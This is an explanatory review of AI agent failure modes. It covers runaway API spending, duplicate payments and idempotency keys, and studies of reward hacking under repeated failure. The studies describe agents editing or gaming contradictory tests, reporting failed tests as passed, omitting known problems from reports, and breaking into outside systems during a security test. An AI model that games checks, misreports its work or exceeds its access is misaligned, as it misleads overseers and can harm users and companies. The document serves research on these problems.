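Whether to interrupt an agent also depends on what it can damage. A loop in a coding puzzle only wastes steps, but an agent with access to a company's cloud account or payment system can run up a large bill or charge a customer twice. An agent that keeps failing may cheat to get past the obstacle. Stopping too early also does harm, especially if the agent reports a success that never happened. Some measures against loops make this more likely.

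### Runaway costs

A report by Mandiant, Google's security company, describes an accounting agent that ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000. Pogorelec (2026) covers the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) gives more detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. A global financial-services provider was using the agent to resolve discrepancies in its ledger and had given it read and write access to its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupting live business transactions. No attacker was involved. Churchill argues that the agent lacked a hard limit that would have stopped it and passed the problem to a person.

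Those figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. An agent that waits for each reply before making its next call could hardly call that fast, so many of the calls probably ran in parallel. If so, a step limit on each line of work might not have been enough without a limit on the total. A rule against exact repeats might also have failed, since an agent trying to force a correction may change its call each time.

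Spending alerts can come too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes but doesn't show its cost in the billing data until a day later. At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent could have spent $1.2 million by then. A limit of 100 calls would have stopped it at about $330.

Some runaway agents don't loop. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that an agent set up $6,531 worth of oversized cloud infrastructure in 24 hours in May 2026. It seems to have bought too much rather than retried a failed action, so a loop detector would probably have missed it, while a spending cap would have caught it. Single incidents like these don't show how often agents run up such bills.

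### A payment that goes through twice

Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer $80. The service takes the money, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the request arrived. If it sends the request again, the customer pays $160.

A unique request key, also called an idempotency key, lets the agent retry the $80 charge without billing the customer twice. The agent attaches a key such as `invoice-1042` to its first request, and the service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result without charging the customer again. If the first request never arrived, the service has no record of the key, so it makes the charge.

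The key has to stay the same when the agent retries a payment and differ between separate payments. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes it as

k = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time period)

where a hash is a function that always turns the same input into the same short code. Including the time period lets the agent make an identical payment later, such as next month's subscription. But it can also cause mistakes at the edges. With ten-minute periods, a request sent at 9:59 and retried at 10:01 would get two different keys, and the customer would pay twice. Two genuine orders for the same item at 10:02 and 10:05 would get the same key, and the service would ignore the second. A key based on the invoice number avoids both problems.

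### When checking first is not enough

If the service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether the payment exists before it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this can't always work. The proof compares two cases that start with the same timeout, one where the request was lost and one where it will take effect after a delay δ.

In the first case, the agent can complete the task only by sending the request again, which it does within some time T. Let λ be the time it takes for a new payment to show up when the agent checks. If

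δ > T + λ

then every check the agent makes before resending finds nothing in the second case too. The agent has seen exactly the same evidence, so it resends there as well, and the customer pays twice.

Waiting solves the problem if the service guarantees that a request takes effect within a maximum time Δ. The agent can then wait for Δ + λ and check once. Without such a guarantee, a request could still take effect after the check, however long the agent waits. In one of Li's tests, the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, with a median of about nine minutes. They were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a request had a 13% chance (ln 2 / ln 180) of still being pending after an hour.

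### How often do agents duplicate an action?

Li measured this in Limbo, a simulation of six services that include payments, email and social media. The agents were given tasks such as billing several customers or announcing a software release, and were told to make every action happen exactly once. The simulation then interfered with one of their requests, and a hidden log recorded everything that took effect. The full study covers 25,930 runs with nine models. The table shows how often the strongest models duplicated an action.

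| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way after the timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the strongest models checked, found that the request had already worked, and moved on. Weaker models created a duplicate in 18% of these runs. When the request was still on its way, agents that checked found nothing and often sent it again. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of Li's results, GPT-5.6 Sol resent the request in 65% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 25%, so a better model lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

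The 74% figure is weak evidence about the agents' judgement, because when the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to suspect a problem. Only a key sent with the original request would have prevented the request from taking effect twice.

When Li changed every service to accept keys, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without any other change. Every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When the services kept their original rules, software that automatically resent failed requests reduced the share of tasks completed with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. That share reached 99% when every service accepted keys and a harness attached them.

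An experiment in RetryBench supports having the harness attach the key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a request that had timed out. They also showed it a second key that offered no protection, and varied how they described that key. Each row of the table covers 40 decisions.

| Description of the second key | Retried with the valid key | Retried with the wrong key | Left the matter open |
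|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |

The larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the valid key every time. Luna's mistakes with the "candidate recovery key" are understandable, since the name suggests the key is meant for this purpose, but its caution with the "unrelated" key is harder to explain.

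The second and third rows also show why a test should measure task completion as well as duplicates. Luna created no duplicates in either case, but it completed the task 39 times in one and 22 times in the other. An agent that never retried anything would create no duplicates but would leave a lot of work undone.

### Does repeated failure lead to cheating?

An agent that can't pass a test honestly can edit the test, or write code that works only for the cases the test checks. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a developer whose coding assistant deleted a test file when the tests failed. To measure such behaviour, the researchers took tasks from established coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the task description. An agent can then pass only by breaking its instructions, which were to follow the description,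 leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 passed the tests for 76% of the software issues in which one expected value had been changed, and for 54% of those with two contradictory checks. In one case, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any string.

Zhong and colleagues also compared agents that could submit once with agents that could submit several times and see which tests had failed. With several submissions, the average cheating rate across models rose from 33% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. But an attempt counts as cheating only if it passes, so extra submissions also give an agent more chances to cheat successfully. The agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard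 ones, perhaps because easy tasks are easier to cheat on. This doesn't fit well with the idea that struggling drives agents to cheat.

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) varied repeated failure more directly. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Five models did every task under three conditions: no pressure, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. Half of the runs also included a mention of a human auditor.

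Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The table covers the three models that cheated.

| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| No pressure | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

This is the best evidence that failure increases cheating, but it has several weaknesses. Ozer and Nti had planned to test both kinds of pressure together in all five models, and that result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They separated the conditions only after seeing the data. The failure condition also appears to have been a statement about past failures rather than a series of real ones, and it came with criticism, so either the statement or the criticism could have caused the increase. Most of the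 cheating happened without any pressure.

Unclear instructions seem to matter more. The agents had been told to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti later added a sentence saying that the description takes priority and the agent should leave the contradictory test failing and report it. With that sentence, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs, even in the runs with the failure condition.

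Cheating can also become a habit within a run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had agents play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory of earlier games and the solution hidden where they could find it. The three models that cheated often did so only after several games, and once they had cheated, they almost always did it again. The late start may reflect how long they took to find the solution rather than a reaction to losing, since they had won some games by then as well as lost some. Repeating a trick that works also makes sense if only winning matters.

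### An internal signal that rises with failure

Other researchers looked for signs of failure inside the model. As a model reads and writes, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can often find a pattern in them that corresponds to a concept. They can measure how strongly the pattern is present. They can also add or subtract it, which is called steering, to see how the model's behaviour changes.

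For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and extracted the pattern of activations for each emotion. They then gave the model coding tasks with impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers within a very short time limit. In one run, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat passed the tests. Strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often, and strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less often. Anthropic stresses that these patterns don't show that the model feels anything.

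These experiments varied the pattern, not the number of failures. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) varied the number, but only by changing what they told the models. They extracted a "going badly" pattern from stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, none of which involved cheating. Then they told three models that a fix had failed the tests for the first time, the second time and so on up to the twentieth. The pattern grew stronger until about the tenth failure and then levelled off. The next sentence stated how many seconds the tests had taken, and changing that number had no comparable effect.

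They next looked at real runs by Qwen3.6-27B on ImpossibleBench tasks. In the ten turns before the agent cheated, the strength of the pattern rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It hardly rose in runs without cheating, but 73% of those runs reached the same level at some point, so a high reading doesn't mean that the agent is about to cheat.

Steering had a large effect on cheating. On a task where the agent normally cheated in 97% of runs, subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern reduced this to 39%, and subtracting twice as much reduced it to zero. On a second task, adding the pattern raised cheating from 41% to 87%. These changes to the pattern were about ten times larger than its natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains only some of the cheating.

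Subtracting the moderate amount of the pattern reduced cheating but led to more useless attempts, because the agents that didn't cheat kept submitting honest fixes until they ran out of submissions, even though they had recognised that the tests were impossible to pass. With the larger amount, the agent repeatedly reported a failed test as passed in 13 of 20 runs, sometimes straight after reading that it had failed. Standard ability tests would hardly reveal this problem, since success on them rarely depends on noticing a failure.

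The pattern doesn't work the same way in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was as strong in runs that failed without cheating as in runs with cheating, although subtracting it still reduced cheating. In Gemma-4-31B, it affected cheating on one benchmark but not on another, where it was unclear whether copying a competitor's work broke the rules.

Together, the experiments suggest that failure can make some models more likely to cheat, but none of them measured how often agents cheated after a controlled number of real failures.

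This is a more speculative explanation for incidents in which agents widened their scope. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test reached the public internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to raise their scores. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that such behaviour is most likely late in long runs on tasks an agent keeps failing. But they studied other models and have no measurements from the agents involved.

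### Giving up early and claiming success

An agent can also stop while it could still finish the task, or hand in unfinished work as finished. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, used GPT-5.5 to label the main cause of each failed run. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, 15% of failures came from stopping too early, the highest share of any agent, and 24% came from cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code never tried to cheat, but 20% of its failures came from checking its own work poorly. Some of the runs that GPT-5.5 judged were its own.

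The harness seems to strongly affect cheating. When GPT-5.5 ran in a different harness, Terminus, cheating accounted for 24 of 42 failures (57%).

Some false reports are honest mistakes. In Li's tests, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. Many could not have known about the duplicate, because a late request took effect after they had checked or the network had copied a request that seemed to go through normally. After a timeout, an agent could still report that the outcome was uncertain.

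In other cases, the agent has the relevant information but leaves it out of its report. Ozer and Nti used two models to review the reasoning and final reports from 467 runs with cheating, including runs by two agent models added to the study later. In 97% of these runs, the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the description, but only 30% of the reports explained the contradiction clearly. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its runs and never explained the conflict clearly. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 runs and explained it in 70 of them. After such a cheat, a report that all tests pass is literally true, which makes the cheating harder for a user to spot.

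### How measures against loops can make this worse

A stuck agent can keep trying, admit failure or falsely claim success. Discouraging repetition makes it less inclined to keep trying, but doesn't determine which of the other two it will do.

Suppose that during training an agent gets a reward of 1 if a checker accepts its work. If it keeps trying, it has a 30% chance of solving the task and makes four repeated calls on average. If it falsely claims success, the checker accepts the claim 20% of the time. Suppose the developers then add a penalty of 0.05 for each repeated call.

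| What the agent does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Falsely claims success | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Admits failure | 0 | 0 |

The agent would do best to keep trying if there were no penalty, but the penalty makes a false claim the best option, so training would favour false claims. The trainer can correct this by penalising a false claim more than an admitted failure. If the agent loses more than 0.25 whenever the checker catches a false claim, the claim's average reward drops below zero (at exactly 0.25, it is 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0), and trying again is once more the best choice.

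The numbers are invented, and no experiment has tested whether penalties for loops lead to more false claims. The closest evidence comes from CodeGym, where training against loops made the agent end tasks sooner. Ending a task there means submitting an answer, whether or not the agent has worked one out. A step limit can have a similar effect if the agent knows the limit is near and the harness accepts whatever it submits last.

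Persistence is also useful. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary software issues from 80% to 83%. Jain and Vedam's runs showed that a tight limit on calls can cut off attempts that would have succeeded. An agent that gives up at the first error would be of little use for most of the tasks people want to hand over.

A better approach is to let agents end an impossible task by flagging it for a human, as Zhong and colleagues did. On the issues with contradictory checks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. It also slightly lowered the agents' performance on solvable tasks.
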